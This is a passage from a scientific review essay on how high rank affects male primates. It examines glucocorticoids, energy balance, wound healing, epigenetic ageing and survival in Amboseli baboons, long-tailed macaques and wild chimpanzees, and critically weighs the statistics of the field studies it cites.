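The papers also differ on glucocorticoid levels. In the 2011 paper, levels rose steadily down the hierarchy. In the 2025 paper, they were similar in low-ranking males and in high-ranking males other than the alpha. The 2011 slope was slight, so grouping the ranks differently could have hidden it. Group size may also explain part of the difference. A male can rank 12th only in a group with at least 12 males, so very low ranks occur only in large groups. The 2025 analysis took group size into account but the final 2011 model did not, so some of the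 apparent effect of low rank in 2011 could have been an effect of living in a large group.

For male baboons at Amboseli, the stress of subordination hypothesis's claim about food now looks doubtful, but its claim about control could still be true. An alpha and a low-ranking male can have similar glucocorticoid levels for almost opposite reasons.

### Why long-tailed macaques stay in balance

Long-tailed macaques are an important test of the mate-guarding explanation, because guarding disrupts their feeding too. For *Mate-guarding constrains feeding activity but not energetic status*, Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues followed the alpha and beta males of three groups in a Sumatran rainforest. They recorded each male's activity every minute, for 2,088 hours in all. They counted a male as guarding if he followed a female for more than five minutes and stayed within 10 metres of her.

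The six males spent an average of 30 percent of their time guarding females, ranging from 8 to 54 percent. A male usually stayed with a female for about four days, but one stayed for 33. On days when a male guarded more, he fed less, and his diet contained a smaller share of fruit and more leaves and flowers. His urinary C-peptide did not change, so apparently his energy balance didn't either.

Girard-Buttoz and colleagues favor the explanation that guarding males also used less energy. The males covered as much ground as usual but climbed less, and climbing takes a lot of effort. It is unclear whether a male climbed less to save energy or only because the female he was following did.

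The main difference from baboons may be that guarding macaques climb less. Skipping a climb into the canopy may save a macaque enough energy to make up for a missed meal. Guarding baboons also move less, but the energy they save is from walking on the ground, which seems to be a negligible part of a primate's energy use, so a shorter route probably does not make up for a missed meal.

Girard-Buttoz and colleagues proposed another explanation, this one for why their long-tailed macaques differ from rhesus macaques. Rhesus males put on fat before a strict mating season and then use it up. Their C-peptide falls during the season, and falls further in high-ranking males. Long-tailed macaques can breed at any time of year, and their top males hold rank by fighting, so these males have to stay fit enough to meet a challenge in any month. Evolution may therefore have favoured males whose energy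 reserves never ran low.

The Amboseli baboons count against this idea. They too breed all year and win rank by fighting, yet their alphas run short of energy. Seasonality may still explain why rhesus males lose condition so visibly, but year-round breeding evidently does not guarantee that a male stays in energy balance.

Part of the contrast may also come from the measurements. The macaque result on guarding and C-peptide is based on 170 urine samples from a single mating period. The estimated effect was close to zero (0.04), but its standard error was 0.10, so the study could have missed a modest loss of energy, especially with a measure as noisy as C-peptide. The study also found no difference between high-ranking and low-ranking males, but it grouped alphas with betas. At Amboseli, that grouping would have combined the alphas, the only males with high glucocorticoids and low T3, with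 males who had neither. Measuring T3 in the macaques' droppings would help show whether the two species really differ.

### Stress without an energy deficit

Girard-Buttoz, Heistermann and colleagues (2014), in *Costs of and Investment in Mate-Guarding in Wild Long-Tailed Macaques (Macaca fascicularis)*, summarise earlier findings from the same population that males guarding females had higher glucocorticoids, watched their surroundings more and received more aggression from others. Their energy balance had held steady, so the extra glucocorticoids most likely came from the social strain of keeping rivals away.

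The burden of guarding also depended on the female. Males spent less time feeding when they guarded females who had never given birth than when they guarded experienced mothers. Among the females who had never given birth, guarding a low-ranking one tended to raise a male's glucocorticoids more than guarding a high-ranking one, though this difference was weaker. A high-ranking mother was therefore the better choice, because she was less demanding to guard and was likely to produce stronger offspring. Males were more vigilant and more aggressive towards rivals when the female they were guarding was high-ranking or had a close bond with them.

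Low T3 shows that Amboseli alphas are under energetic stress, but it doesn't rule out social stress as well. If mate guarding is socially stressful for macaques, it may be for baboons too, and both kinds of stress would raise glucocorticoids at the same time. The 2011 study found that alphas and betas face similar challenges, but this does not settle the question because it compared the males over long periods, not specifically during consortships.

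### Guarding less than they could

The strain of guarding would limit an alpha's success if it made him guard fewer females. Primatologists use the priority-of-access model to estimate how many he should be able to guard. The model assumes that a male can guard only one female at a time. If one female is fertile, the alpha should guard her. If two are fertile at once, the alpha should guard one and the beta the other, and so on down the hierarchy.

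Alphas at Amboseli often get fewer matings than the model predicts, while betas get slightly more. Alphas also usually hold their rank for a fairly short time. Gesquiere suggested in 2011 that alphas may miss out on matings because high glucocorticoids and testosterone harm their health. If so, this harm also limits what a male gains from being alpha.

But alpha long-tailed macaques also fall short of this prediction, and nobody has found that guarding leaves them low on energy. Alphas might lose matings for other reasons. Alpha chacma baboons seem to let other males mate in return for a lower risk of infanticide and a longer tenure as alpha. In yellow baboons, a female's willingness to cooperate with a guarding male depends partly on her bond with him, so some females may be harder to guard. If exhaustion explains why the Amboseli alphas lose matings, an alpha should be more likely to leave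 a fertile female unguarded when his T3 is already low.

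## Amboseli baboons: injury, ageing and survival of high-ranking males

High glucocorticoids and a shortage of energy matter most to a male if they slow his recovery from wounds, age him faster or shorten his life. Researchers at Amboseli have looked for all three effects. Alphas there recover from wounds faster than other males, but their DNA carries chemical marks typical of older animals, and high-ranking males may die somewhat earlier.

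### Which males get wounded

Male baboons have long canine teeth, but Drews (1996), in *Contexts and patterns of injuries in free-ranging male baboons (Papio Cynocephalus)*, found that less than 1 percent of aggressive contests between males caused a wound. Even so, a male was injured by another male about once every month and a half. At those rates, he had at least 100 contests for every injury, or more than two a day. Most wounds were slashes from canine teeth, mainly on the head, and they took an average of three weeks to heal.

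Sometimes the winner of a fight was the one wounded. Drews found no simple relationship between the number of wounds in a fight and the presence of receptive females or newly arrived males. But the four fights with the most injuries all involved males in their prime who had recently moved into a group or were trying to. Newcomers' challenges to the resident alpha also caused wounds. A male may therefore be in most danger when he enters a new group and fights for a place in its hierarchy.

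MacCormick, MacNulty and colleagues (2012), in *Male and female aggression*, analyzed 20 years of records on olive baboons at Gombe in Tanzania. Both sexes received the most wounds at the ages when they competed hardest for rank. The risk of a wound rose with rank among males who had moved in from other groups, but rank made no difference among females, who do not usually fight to rise in rank.

Archie, Altmann and Alberts (2012) found a different pattern at Amboseli, where injury rates were highest in middle-aged, mid-ranking males (Daily Herald, *Baboons show life at the top can be good for your health*). Their study, summarised in the Amboseli Baboon Research Project's *Social status predicts wound healing in males*, used records of 633 injuries and illnesses in 166 adult males between 1982 and 2009. An alpha may need to fight less than a mid-ranking male, who has close rivals above and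 below him. The Amboseli figures also cover all adult males, whereas the Gombe finding concerns only immigrants.

The two sites may also differ in which wounds the observers recorded. Amboseli observers recorded about 0.8 injuries or illnesses per male per year, over roughly 800 male-years (one male-year is one male observed for one year). Drews's rate works out at eight injuries a year. Taniguchi and Matsumoto-Oda (2018), in *Wound healing in wild male baboons*, checked seven male olive baboons in Kenya almost daily and found about 12 wounds per male per year. Archie and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed many mild cases, so their results mainly describe more serious injuries.

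Few of these wounds seem to be fatal. None of the 61 wounds that Taniguchi and Matsumoto-Oda recorded was, and they concluded that wounds of up to 800 square millimetres have little effect on a male's survival. But they followed only seven males for one year, so they could easily have missed a rare death. At Amboseli, three of the 633 cases ended in death. The true number could be higher, because observers had no further information on another 17 cases, perhaps in some because the male went missing.

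Injury is more dangerous for rhesus macaques than for the Amboseli baboons. *Reduced injury risk links sociality to survival in a group-living primate*, which covers ten years and more than 1,000 injuries, reports that an injured animal's risk of death was three times that of an uninjured one. It also found fewer injuries among high-status males, with status measured by how long a male had been in his group. Rhesus males mostly rise by waiting their turn, so a high-ranking male may have got there without many fights, whereas baboon males have to fight for their rank.

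### Alphas heal fastest

In 448 cases in which they could follow a male's recovery from wounds, Archie and colleagues found that alphas healed faster than all other males, including those just below them. High-ranking males took about 25 days to recover and low-ranking males about 31, the Daily Herald reported. If alphas' high glucocorticoids and testosterone weakened their immune systems, their wounds should have healed slowly.

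The statistical model estimated the chance that a male who had not yet healed would heal at a given time. After accounting for age, group size and type of injury, this chance was 2.67 times as high for males at the top of the hierarchy as for those at the bottom. The ratio seems large compared with the difference between 25 and 31 days because it compares the two extremes of rank, while 25 and 31 days are typical healing times for broad groups of males.

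Old age explains little of the difference. Older males healed more slowly when Archie and colleagues left rank out of the model, but most of this effect disappeared when they added rank.

Alphas' wounds were also no milder than those of other males. They averaged 4.8 centimetres, compared with 3.8 for other high-ranking males and 3.9 for low-ranking males, although these differences could be due to chance. About 47 percent of alphas' injuries and illnesses affected how they moved, slightly more than in the other two groups. Observers checked on males of all ranks equally often, so alphas did not appear to recover faster because they were checked more often.

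Low-ranking males fell ill more often than high-ranking males, but the evidence for this is weaker. Rank explained only a quarter of the variation in illness rates between ranks, and the observers had 11 to 17 male-years of data for each of the lowest ranks, compared with 100 for alphas. Only 19 of the 448 cases in the healing analysis were illnesses, so the finding that alphas recover faster is almost entirely about wounds and limps. Alphas could still be worse at fighting off infections.

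These results are evidence against the simple idea that high rank weakens a male's body, but they do not show that high rank strengthens it, because healthy males are probably more likely to become alpha. An alpha might heal faster than his rivals but more slowly than he would at a lower rank. Comparing the same males' healing times at different ranks, as Gesquiere did for hormones, would help show whether rank itself affects healing.

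Michaela Hau, a physiologist not involved in the research, told the Daily Herald that the alphas' high hormone readings could come from many short spikes. Earlier research had linked such spikes to faster healing, especially of the skin. Researchers cannot tell frequent spikes from a constantly high level by measuring hormones in droppings. Hau's suggestion fits the hypothesis that dominant animals have acute stress and subordinates have chronic stress. It fits less well with the later T3 results, which suggest that an alpha's energy deficit is sustained.

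The Amboseli Baboon Research Project raises another possibility, that the effect of glucocorticoids depends on an animal's physical and social circumstances. If so, an alpha male and a low-ranking male with the same hormone level could differ greatly in health.

Research on other species does little to settle the matter. *Social status, immune response and parasitism in males*, a meta-analysis, found little support for the idea that dominant males sacrifice immunity for reproduction, or for the idea that stress suppresses subordinates' immunity. But 89 percent of the immune studies used captive males, which are fed and do not have to miss meals to guard females. These studies could easily miss weaker immunity in dominant males in the wild.

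### How an epigenetic clock estimates age

A male can heal well and still be ageing quickly. Researchers measure ageing with epigenetic clocks, which estimate an animal's age from methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA. The tags attach mainly at CpG sites, where the DNA letter C is followed by a G. They don't change the genetic code, but they can affect how active nearby genes are. The share of DNA copies with a tag rises steadily with age at some sites and falls at others.

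Anderson, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *High social status males experience accelerated epigenetic aging in wild baboons*, built a clock from 277 blood samples from 245 Amboseli baboons. They knew nearly all the birth dates to within a few days. They measured methylation at 458,504 sites and looked for a weighted sum that came close to the animals' true ages:

predicted age = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + b₅₇₃m₅₇₃

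Each m is the methylation level at one site, and each b is that site's weight in the clock. The starting value b₀ is the same for every animal.

The data had more than 1,600 sites for every sample, so an ordinary regression could match the known ages perfectly by chance and then fail on the next baboon. Anderson and colleagues avoided this by using elastic net regression, which penalises large weights. A site stays in the formula only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, and 573 sites remained. To test the clock, the researchers predicted each sample's age using a version built from all the other samples.

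The predicted ages had a median error of 1.1 years overall and 0.85 years for males, making them about as accurate as estimates from tooth wear. Some of this error is noise, but an animal whose predicted age is well above its true age may also be ageing faster than usual. The researchers therefore looked for traits associated with the difference between predicted and true age.

### Rank and epigenetic age

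Alphas' ages as estimated by the clock were an average of 10.95 months above their actual ages, equivalent to 11.5 percent of a male's expected adult life. The clock's typical error for a single male is roughly as large, so the pattern is visible only in the average, and a blood test could not show that a particular alpha was ageing fast.

The 10.95 months may also overstate the effect of rank. Anderson and colleagues trained the clock on both sexes, and among adults, predicted age rises faster with true age in males than in females, so the clock could make adult males in general look too old. Comparing males with one another avoids this problem. Each step up the hierarchy added 0.078 years, about four weeks, to a male's predicted age. An alpha would look about eight months older than a tenth-ranked male of the same age.

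Female rank had no detectable effect on epigenetic age. Females usually inherit a place just below their mothers, so they do not need to build and maintain a body that can win fights. Among males of similar rank, those with more muscle for their age were also epigenetically older. Anderson and colleagues suggest that investing in a strong body may speed up ageing, in which case epigenetic age would reflect how competitive a male is rather than the effects of holding high rank.

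Research on gene activity supports this suggestion. In a 2018 paper listed by Duke Today (2018), Amanda Lea and colleagues describe the gene activity associated with high rank as a precursor to high status in male baboons. If this gene activity appears before a male becomes alpha, being alpha cannot have caused it.

The researchers had two samples from different dates for 14 males, 13 of which had changed rank in between. These males had higher predicted ages relative to their actual ages when they ranked higher. One male rose from 18th to alpha in 0.79 years, while his predicted age rose by 2.6 years. Two males that had fallen a long way in rank had lower predicted ages in their second sample than in their first.

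Comparing each male with himself rules out fixed differences between males, such as genes or a hard early life, but not changes in condition. For example, gaining muscle may both raise a male's rank and make him look epigenetically older. When Anderson and colleagues adjusted rank for body mass, the relationship between rank and epigenetic age in these 14 males was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

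### Lasting damage or a passing state

The fall in two males' predicted ages suggests that the clock partly measures something temporary, because a measure of accumulated damage should not normally decrease. Ryan and Kuzawa (2021), in *The temporary cost of dominance*, conclude that the harmful effects of dominance seem reversible, and that this kind of epigenetic ageing might not affect how long a baboon lives.

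One proposed explanation is that a new alpha's blood may look older because he has a different mixture of immune cells, even though the rest of his body has not aged any faster. The clock uses DNA from immune cells in the blood, and a male's immune system changes when his rank does.

Other tissues might give different results. Petrova, Simoroz and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Human Primates as a Comprehensive Model for Studying Epigenetic Markers of Aging*, describe a study of vervet monkeys that compared age-related methylation changes in several organs. Changes in blood correlated at 0.63 with those in the liver but only 0.14 with those in the cerebral cortex. An alpha's blood may therefore indicate little about the condition of his brain. Petrova and colleagues also warn that a methylation mark can change with age without causing age-related decline.

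The baboon clock has another weakness as a measure of health, because it evidently does not reflect some of the things that determine when a baboon dies. In female baboons at Amboseli, early hardship is one of the best predictors of a short life and strong social bonds are one of the best predictors of a long one, but neither had any detectable effect on epigenetic age.

The alphas' results still matter. Ryan and Kuzawa note that people whose epigenetic age exceeds their actual age tend to die sooner. A temporary state can also do lasting harm if a male stays in it long enough. Testing whether this happens in baboons requires knowing how long high-ranking males live.

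### Do high-ranking males die younger?

The lifespans of male baboons are hard to measure because males move between groups. Campos, Villavicencio and colleagues (2020), in *Social bonds, social status and survival in wild baboons*, analyzed 35 years of records on 277 adult males. Only 41 were known to have died. Another 129 were still alive when the records ended, and 107 had disappeared, having either died or joined a group that nobody was studying. None of the 265 females had disappeared without explanation.

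Leaving out the missing males would have discarded much of the evidence, and counting them all as dead would have made males seem to die too young. Campos and colleagues instead used what they knew about when males usually change groups to estimate how likely each missing male was to have died. They combined this with a model of the risk of death, or mortality hazard:

hazard = a × e^(bx) × e^(k₁ × rank + k₂ × bonds)

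Here x is the number of years since a male reached adulthood, a is his risk when he reached adulthood, and b is how quickly the risk rises with age. Bonds are the strength of his grooming relationships with his three closest female partners. Rank and bonds are measured in standard deviations (a measure of how much males typically differ) above or below the average for a male's age.

A male one standard deviation above average in rank had a hazard about 13 percent higher, so e^k₁ is 1.13. A male one standard deviation above average in bonds had a hazard about 28 percent lower, so e^k₂ is 0.72. For a male above average on both, the model multiplies the two:

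1.13 × 0.72 = 0.81

A high-ranking male whose social bonds are one standard deviation stronger than average has a risk of death at any age about 19 percent lower than that of an average male (1.13 × 0.72 = 0.81). If his bonds are instead one standard deviation weaker than average, his risk is 57 percent higher than the average male's (1.13 ÷ 0.72 = 1.57).

About half of the males who reach adulthood die between the ages of 8 and 13, which gives a rough idea of what these figures mean in practice. If 50 of every 100 average males survive this period, the share of any other group that survives is 0.5 raised to the power of its relative hazard:

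| Male, compared with others of his age | Relative hazard | Survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank, average bonds | 1.00 | 50 |
| High rank, average bonds | 1.13 | 46 |
| High rank, strong bonds | 0.81 | 57 |
| High rank, weak bonds | 1.57 | 34 |

The table assumes that a male keeps the same relative rank and bonds throughout, which few males would. It also treats 13 percent as exact, although the effect of rank is quite uncertain. The 95 percent credible interval, which under the model has a 95 percent probability of containing the true effect, includes zero, but the narrower 68 percent interval does not. If both intervals leave equal probability on either side, the model implies a probability between 84 and 97.5 percent that high rank raises mortality. This is reasonable evidence that it does, but Gesquiere's comment to BBC Wildlife that alphas die younger makes the evidence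 sound stronger than it is.

The true effect of high rank on survival could be larger than 13 percent. Males in good condition are more likely both to reach high rank and to survive, which would hide some of the harm. The same bias would make bonds with females look more protective than they are, since a healthy male may also find it easier to maintain them. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation for either result.

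Missing males add to the uncertainty because they may have either died or left the group. If high-ranking males seldom leave while they are doing well, a high-ranking male who disappeared would be more likely to have died than a low-ranking male who disappeared. A model that ignored this would underestimate the risk of high rank.

The study also could not separate alphas from other high-ranking males. Campos and colleagues used proportional rank, averaged over each year of a male's life, so a male who was alpha for four months and fifth for the other eight would count as fairly high-ranking. If only alphas die early, as their unusual hormone levels might suggest, an analysis across all ranks would dilute the effect.

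The studies of epigenetic ageing and survival measured rank differently, so their results may not reflect the same process. Campos and colleagues measured how high a male ranked for his age. Anderson and colleagues also tested this measure, but it did not help to predict a male's epigenetic age once they accounted for his actual rank. A 15-year-old who ranks sixth, for example, might rank very high for his age without showing much epigenetic ageing. No one has yet shown that the males who looked epigenetically old were the ones who died early.

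If high rank does shorten lives, it is unclear how. Predators and scavengers at Amboseli quickly eat the bodies of dead baboons, so the cause of death is hard to establish (Alberts 2018, *Social influences on survival and reproduction*). A high-ranking male who disappears could have died from an infected wound, or a lion could have caught him while he was exhausted from guarding a female.

### Glucocorticoids and lifespan in females

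Researchers have better evidence on glucocorticoids and lifespan in female baboons than in males. Females stay in the group they were born in, so researchers can collect their droppings for years and usually find out when they die. At Amboseli, a study of 242 females linked high long-term glucocorticoid levels to shorter lives.

This makes it more plausible that an alpha's high glucocorticoids could shorten his life, but there are several reasons not to apply the result directly to males. A female's glucocorticoids can stay high for most of her adult life, whereas most males are alpha only briefly, if at all. Suppose a male lives for eight years as an adult and is alpha for two of them, with glucocorticoids 6 percent above other males' levels while he is alpha. His adult average would rise by only 1.5 percent. Such a small increase would probably have little effect on his lifespan, unless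 a short period of high glucocorticoids does lasting damage.

The females' high glucocorticoids may not have caused their early deaths either, since illness or hunger could explain both. The result also doesn't show that high rank harms females, since Campos and colleagues found no relationship between a female's rank and her survival.

Alphas' wounds healed fastest despite their high glucocorticoids, which is another reason for caution. A direct test would measure males' glucocorticoids over many years and compare males who were alpha for a long time with those who held the rank only briefly. It would need many more males with confirmed deaths than the 41 in the survival study.

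## Chimpanzees: the cost of constant displays and challenges

At Amboseli, an alpha baboon's hormones did not depend on how often he threatened other males. Aggression seems to matter more for male chimpanzees at Kanyawara, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where Muller and colleagues concluded that it is the main reason high-ranking males have high glucocorticoids. Most of this aggression consists of displays, in which a male charges about with his hair on end, dragging branches and stamping, often without touching anyone.

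Since 1987, researchers have followed the Kanyawara community, which has about 50 members, including 9 to 11 adult males. Between 1997 and 2017, observers collected 8,029 urine samples from 20 adult males by holding a plastic bag on a pole under a chimpanzee in a tree or by taking urine from leaves. Muller and colleagues corrected for dilution using each sample's density instead of its creatinine, so that lightly muscled males did not get misleadingly high readings.

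They worked out ranks with Elo ratings, a system first used for chess players. After every contest, the winner takes points from the loser:

points gained = 20 × (1 − p)

Here p is the winner's chance of winning, calculated from the two males' earlier ratings. A win between equally rated males moves 10 points from the loser to the winner, and a win by a male with only a 10 percent chance moves 18. The researchers counted a male as the winner if his opponent fled, screamed or gave a pant-grunt, a call that chimpanzees direct at their superiors. Because the ratings change with every contest, the researchers could give each male a rank for each day.

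Muller and colleagues classed the four weeks before each rank reversal between two adult males as unstable. There were 145 reversals, or about one every seven weeks, and 35 percent of days were unstable. The reversals came in clusters, with none from mid-2001 to early 2003 and many in 2006. This is much better evidence about instability than the one to three upheavals in the olive baboon, chacma and mandrill studies. However, days after a reversal counted as stable unless they fell in the four weeks before another one.

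### How steeply glucocorticoids rise with rank

The statistical model used natural logarithms of glucocorticoid levels and a rank scale running from 0 for the lowest-ranking male to 1 for the alpha. The coefficient for rank was 0.494, and instability changed it by 0.122. The published table does not name the baseline, but the usual software setting would make it a stable hierarchy. That gives these ratios between the alpha's level and the lowest-ranking male's:

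- stable periods: e^0.494 = 1.64
- unstable periods: e^(0.494 + 0.122) = 1.85

The alpha's glucocorticoids were therefore about 64 percent higher than the lowest-ranking male's in stable periods and 85 percent higher in unstable ones. With ten males in the hierarchy, each step up in rank adds about 6 percent in a stable period. Given the standard error of 0.168, the stable-period difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 128 percent.

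Glucocorticoid levels in these males fell by about 13 percent an hour over the day, so the difference between the top and bottom of the hierarchy was about the same as the normal fall over three and a half hours.

Alphas at Kanyawara showed no increase beyond what their rank predicted. At Amboseli, the alpha differed from other high-ranking males, but among these chimpanzees the second- and third-ranking males also showed much of the increase.

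The effect of rank on glucocorticoids varied widely between males, with a standard deviation of 0.60, which is larger than the average effect. If these differences follow a bell curve, glucocorticoids stayed level or fell with rising rank in about one male in five. Some chimpanzees may therefore hold high rank with little physiological strain, as some of Sapolsky's olive baboons did.

Instability raised an alpha's glucocorticoids by roughly 11 percent but made little difference to those of the lowest-ranking males. The two males who were about to swap ranks had no larger increase than others of similar rank. Muller and colleagues suggest that a reversal near the bottom threatens every male ranked above it. A young male usually starts by challenging the lowest-ranking adults, who are often elderly, and moves on to stronger opponents if he wins. A simpler possibility is that fighting spreads.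 Males of all ranks were more aggressive in months with more unstable days, so an alpha could have been reacting to the general rise in aggression.

The results also count against the idea that dominant males' glucocorticoids peak sharply during contests but stay low the rest of the time. Higher-ranking males had higher levels even when no rank reversal was approaching and no mother with a full sexual swelling was nearby. (Male chimpanzees compete mainly for females who have already given birth, and the swelling shows when one may be fertile.) High-ranking males kept displaying during these periods, however, so their glucocorticoids might still be low if researchers could take every sample after hours of calm, as Sapolsky did with his baboons.

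### Giving and receiving aggression

From 2005, observers also kept detailed records of aggression. Muller and colleagues used them to compare each male's average glucocorticoid level in a month with the aggression he gave and received. They counted threats, displays, chases and attacks as aggression given, but only chases and attacks as aggression received, because observers could not always tell which animal a display was meant for.

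Glucocorticoids rose with both giving and receiving aggression, but the coefficient was 1.97 for receiving it and 0.42 for giving it. Being chased or attacked therefore raised glucocorticoids nearly five times as much per incident as giving aggression. Most of the aggression that males gave was displays, so this ratio does not compare a victim's stress with his attacker's. The ratio is also imprecise, because the standard error for receiving aggression is about half the coefficient.

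Giving aggression still mattered more overall than receiving it because it was about ten times as common. If each act given counts as 1 point and each chase or attack received counts as 5, ten acts given add 10 points, compared with 5 for one attack received.

The same scoring shows why high-ranking males end up worse off. The rates below come from the published models, for a 15-year-old male (the models' baseline age), and assume that the average male was halfway up the hierarchy:

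| Male | Aggression given in 10 hours | Chases and attacks received in 10 hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 20 | 0.4 | 20 + (5 × 0.4) = 22 |
| Lowest-ranking | 5 | 1.7 | 5 + (5 × 1.7) = 13.5 |

The lowest-ranking male is chased and attacked about four times as often as the alpha, and this aggression makes up most of his score. So subordinates do face the kind of stress that the stress of subordination hypothesis predicts. But the alpha directs so much more aggression at others that his total score is higher.

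When Muller and colleagues included aggression in the model, the coefficient for rank fell from 0.494 to 0.132 and was no longer statistically significant. They took this as evidence that aggression explains the effect of rank. Aggression probably explains much of the effect, but the standard error was 0.262, so a coefficient as large as 0.494 is still possible. The two models also used different data. The first used single samples going back to 1997, while the second used monthly averages from 2005 onwards.

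### Groups that split and rejoin

High-ranking males could in principle save energy by displaying only when a rival challenged them. The Amboseli alphas may do something like this, scaring rivals off with a raised eyebrow. Muller and colleagues think chimpanzees cannot rely on this because of how their communities are organised.

A chimpanzee community splits into smaller parties, which separate, meet and exchange members, a pattern primatologists call fission–fusion. An alpha chimpanzee therefore cannot watch all his rivals all day, as an alpha baboon can in a troop that stays together. Male chimpanzees also form coalitions, and two or three lower-ranking males together can defeat a male who would beat any of them alone.

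If the second- and third-ranking males spend several days in a different party from the alpha, they may form an alliance against him without his knowing. When the parties meet, he displays. If the two males pant-grunt or move out of his way, he probably still outranks them. But he can't infer from this what they will do after the next separation, so he has to display again each time they meet.

Muller's explanation fits the fact that a large share of chimpanzee aggression happens when parties reunite. It also explains why high-ranking males are more aggressive even in stable periods without fertile mothers. A hierarchy can look stable because no ranks change, even though the males at the top have to keep defending theirs. The explanation would be more convincing if high-ranking males displayed more after long separations than after short ones.

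### The stress of a single fight

Displays can be stressful because they are physically demanding and socially risky. A male runs upright, throws branches and pounds on tree trunks, and is sometimes panting by the end. If he attacks a weaker male, he may end up fleeing from the victim's allies.

In *Single Aggressive Interactions Increase Urinary Glucocorticoid Levels in Wild Male Chimpanzees*, Wittig, Crockford and colleagues (2015) tried to find out which matters more. They followed nine adult males in Uganda's Budongo Forest and collected each male's urine for six hours after either an aggressive encounter or a long rest. Glucocorticoids from an event peak in chimpanzee urine about two to five hours later, so early samples reflect the male's state before the event and later ones reflect the event itself.

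Wittig and colleagues expressed the later glucocorticoid level as a percentage of the earlier one. After ten rests the average was 85 percent, as expected, since glucocorticoids fall during the day. After 14 aggressive encounters it was 112 percent. The average was 107 percent for aggressors and 113 percent for victims, but only four of the 14 results came from aggressors.

If the physical effort caused the increase, longer and rougher fights should have had a larger effect. The published cases show no sign of this:

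| Type of encounter | Cases | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 115% |
| 2 minutes | 5 | 116% |
| 3 minutes | 4 | 102% |
| With physical contact | 9 | 111% |
| Without physical contact | 5 | 113% |

Wittig and colleagues concluded that psychological factors probably matter more than energy use, but warned that their sample was small. The alpha male was the victim in two encounters, and his level was 170 percent after one and 82 percent after the other. With so much variation, 14 cases were too few to detect a moderate effect of effort. No encounter lasted more than three minutes. Physical contact is also a poor measure of effort, since a long charge may be more tiring than a slap.

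A male's body may also prepare for a fight that turns out to be short. Another researcher found that chimpanzees' glucocorticoids rose before hunts and boundary patrols. If the body releases fuel according to how much it may need, the rise in glucocorticoids would not match the length of the fight, even though it serves to supply energy. For a similar reason, Muller and colleagues doubt that physical and psychological stress can be cleanly separated.

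The effect of rank better supports the psychological explanation. Each step up the hierarchy added about 5 percentage points to a male's increase after an encounter. There is no obvious reason an alpha would use more energy in a fight of the same length, but he has more to lose from a defeat. If this holds in larger samples, high-ranking chimpanzees are under more strain for two reasons, because they direct more aggression at others and react more strongly each time.

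### Lost feeding time and energy balance

High-ranking chimpanzees also seem to be short of energy. Thompson, Muller and colleagues (2009), in *Urinary C-peptide Tracks Seasonal and Individual Variation in Energy Balance*, found that low-ranking males at Kanyawara consistently had more urinary C-peptide, a marker of energy balance, than dominant males. Dominant males get first choice of food, so their poorer energy balance suggests that they use a lot more energy or spend less time eating.

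Competition for mates reduces feeding. Muller and colleagues cite an earlier Kanyawara study in which males fed 25.5 percent less, or about an hour less a day, when fertile mothers were available. They did not compensate by eating better food. A male baboon guarding a female loses feeding time because he has to follow her. Among chimpanzees, dominant males lose it trying to stop others from mating, subordinates lose it looking for chances to mate unseen, and all of them lose it watching the females and one another.

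Males of all ranks lost feeding time, so the loss is a cost of seeking mates more than of high rank. It also does not easily explain why dominant males had lower C-peptide than subordinates. The energy dominant males use in displays is a more likely cause.

The presence of a fertile mother raised glucocorticoids by about 19 percent in males of all ranks. The effect remained after Muller and colleagues accounted for aggression, which suggests that lost meals and constant watchfulness add to the stress of fighting.

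The amount of fruit in the diet, by contrast, generally did not affect males' glucocorticoids at any rank, apparently because the chimpanzees could fall back on plentiful leaves and stems. Muller and colleagues had expected low-ranking males to suffer most when fruit was scarce, because stronger males would push them away from the best trees. Males' glucocorticoids did rise during four months in 1998, when ripe fruit made up only 20 percent of feeding observations, compared with a long-term average of 64 percent. Low-ranking males may suffer more in forests where such shortages are common.

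### Taï: more stress during upheavals, but less fighting

Researchers in Taï National Park, Ivory Coast, reached a different conclusion after analysing 983 urine samples collected from ten males in two communities between 2013 and 2015. High-ranking males were more aggressive, as at Kanyawara, but neither rank nor aggression had a statistically significant relationship with cortisol.

At Taï, male chimpanzees of all ranks had about 49 percent higher cortisol when the hierarchy was highly unstable than when it was stable. Researchers counted the week before and the week after a rank change as unstable, and called the instability high if the alpha changed or at least three males changed rank. Yet males directed about 29 percent less aggression at others during these highly unstable periods, which is good evidence that uncertainty can be stressful without extra fighting. They may have avoided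 fights because they could no longer predict who would win.

However, much of the evidence comes from a single upheaval in one community that lasted nearly five months. The early baboon studies had the same weakness.

Muller and colleagues raise two objections to the finding on rank. The first is that the Taï communities had unusually few adult males after a period of high mortality. Only two males in one community and three in the other were fully adult throughout the study, and the rest were adolescents for at least part of it. An alpha male with one or two serious rivals may face less uncertainty than one with ten.

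This is plausible, but the males at Taï still competed for rank even though there were few of them. Researchers saw 12 rank changes, and the alpha position in one community changed hands twice. The ten males' average cortisol levels suggest that the security of a male's rank may matter more than the number of males, though two communities are too few to establish this. In the community where the same male remained alpha throughout, he had lower cortisol than three of the other four males. In the community with the takeovers, the male with the highest average rank also had the highest cortisol.

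The second objection is that the Taï researchers corrected for dilution with creatinine, which inflates adolescents' readings and could therefore hide a cost of high rank. This bias is real, but the model also accounted for age, which should have removed some of it. The rest probably made the effect of rank look smaller, but may not have hidden it completely.

The published estimates suggest a simpler way to reconcile the results from Taï and Kanyawara. At Taï, cortisol tended to rise with rank, and the highest-ranking male had an estimated 33 percent more than the lowest, with a 95 percent interval from about 6 to 67 percent. That interval includes the 64 percent estimated for stable periods at Kanyawara. It also excludes zero, although the study's formal significance test gave a p-value of 0.12, which is not significant. Such a disagreement is unsurprising with only ten males. The Taï results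 are therefore weak evidence that rank has a smaller effect there, rather than evidence that it has none.

The difference over aggression is harder to explain, though timing may account for part of it. The Taï researchers compared each urine sample with all the aggression they had seen earlier that day, including acts too recent to have affected the sample. The Kanyawara study used monthly averages, which avoid this problem.

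Aggression may also be less dangerous at Taï. Males there attacked slightly more often than at Kanyawara, but the Taï researchers note that injuries were few and that killings are rarer than at most other sites. Kanyawara may be relatively dangerous. Lonsdorf, Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Sex differences in health burdens across the lifespan in wild chimpanzees*, found that injuries were more likely there than in two communities at Gombe in Tanzania, although observers saw the Kanyawara chimpanzees slightly more often. Starting a fight should be more stressful where it is more likely to end in a serious wound.

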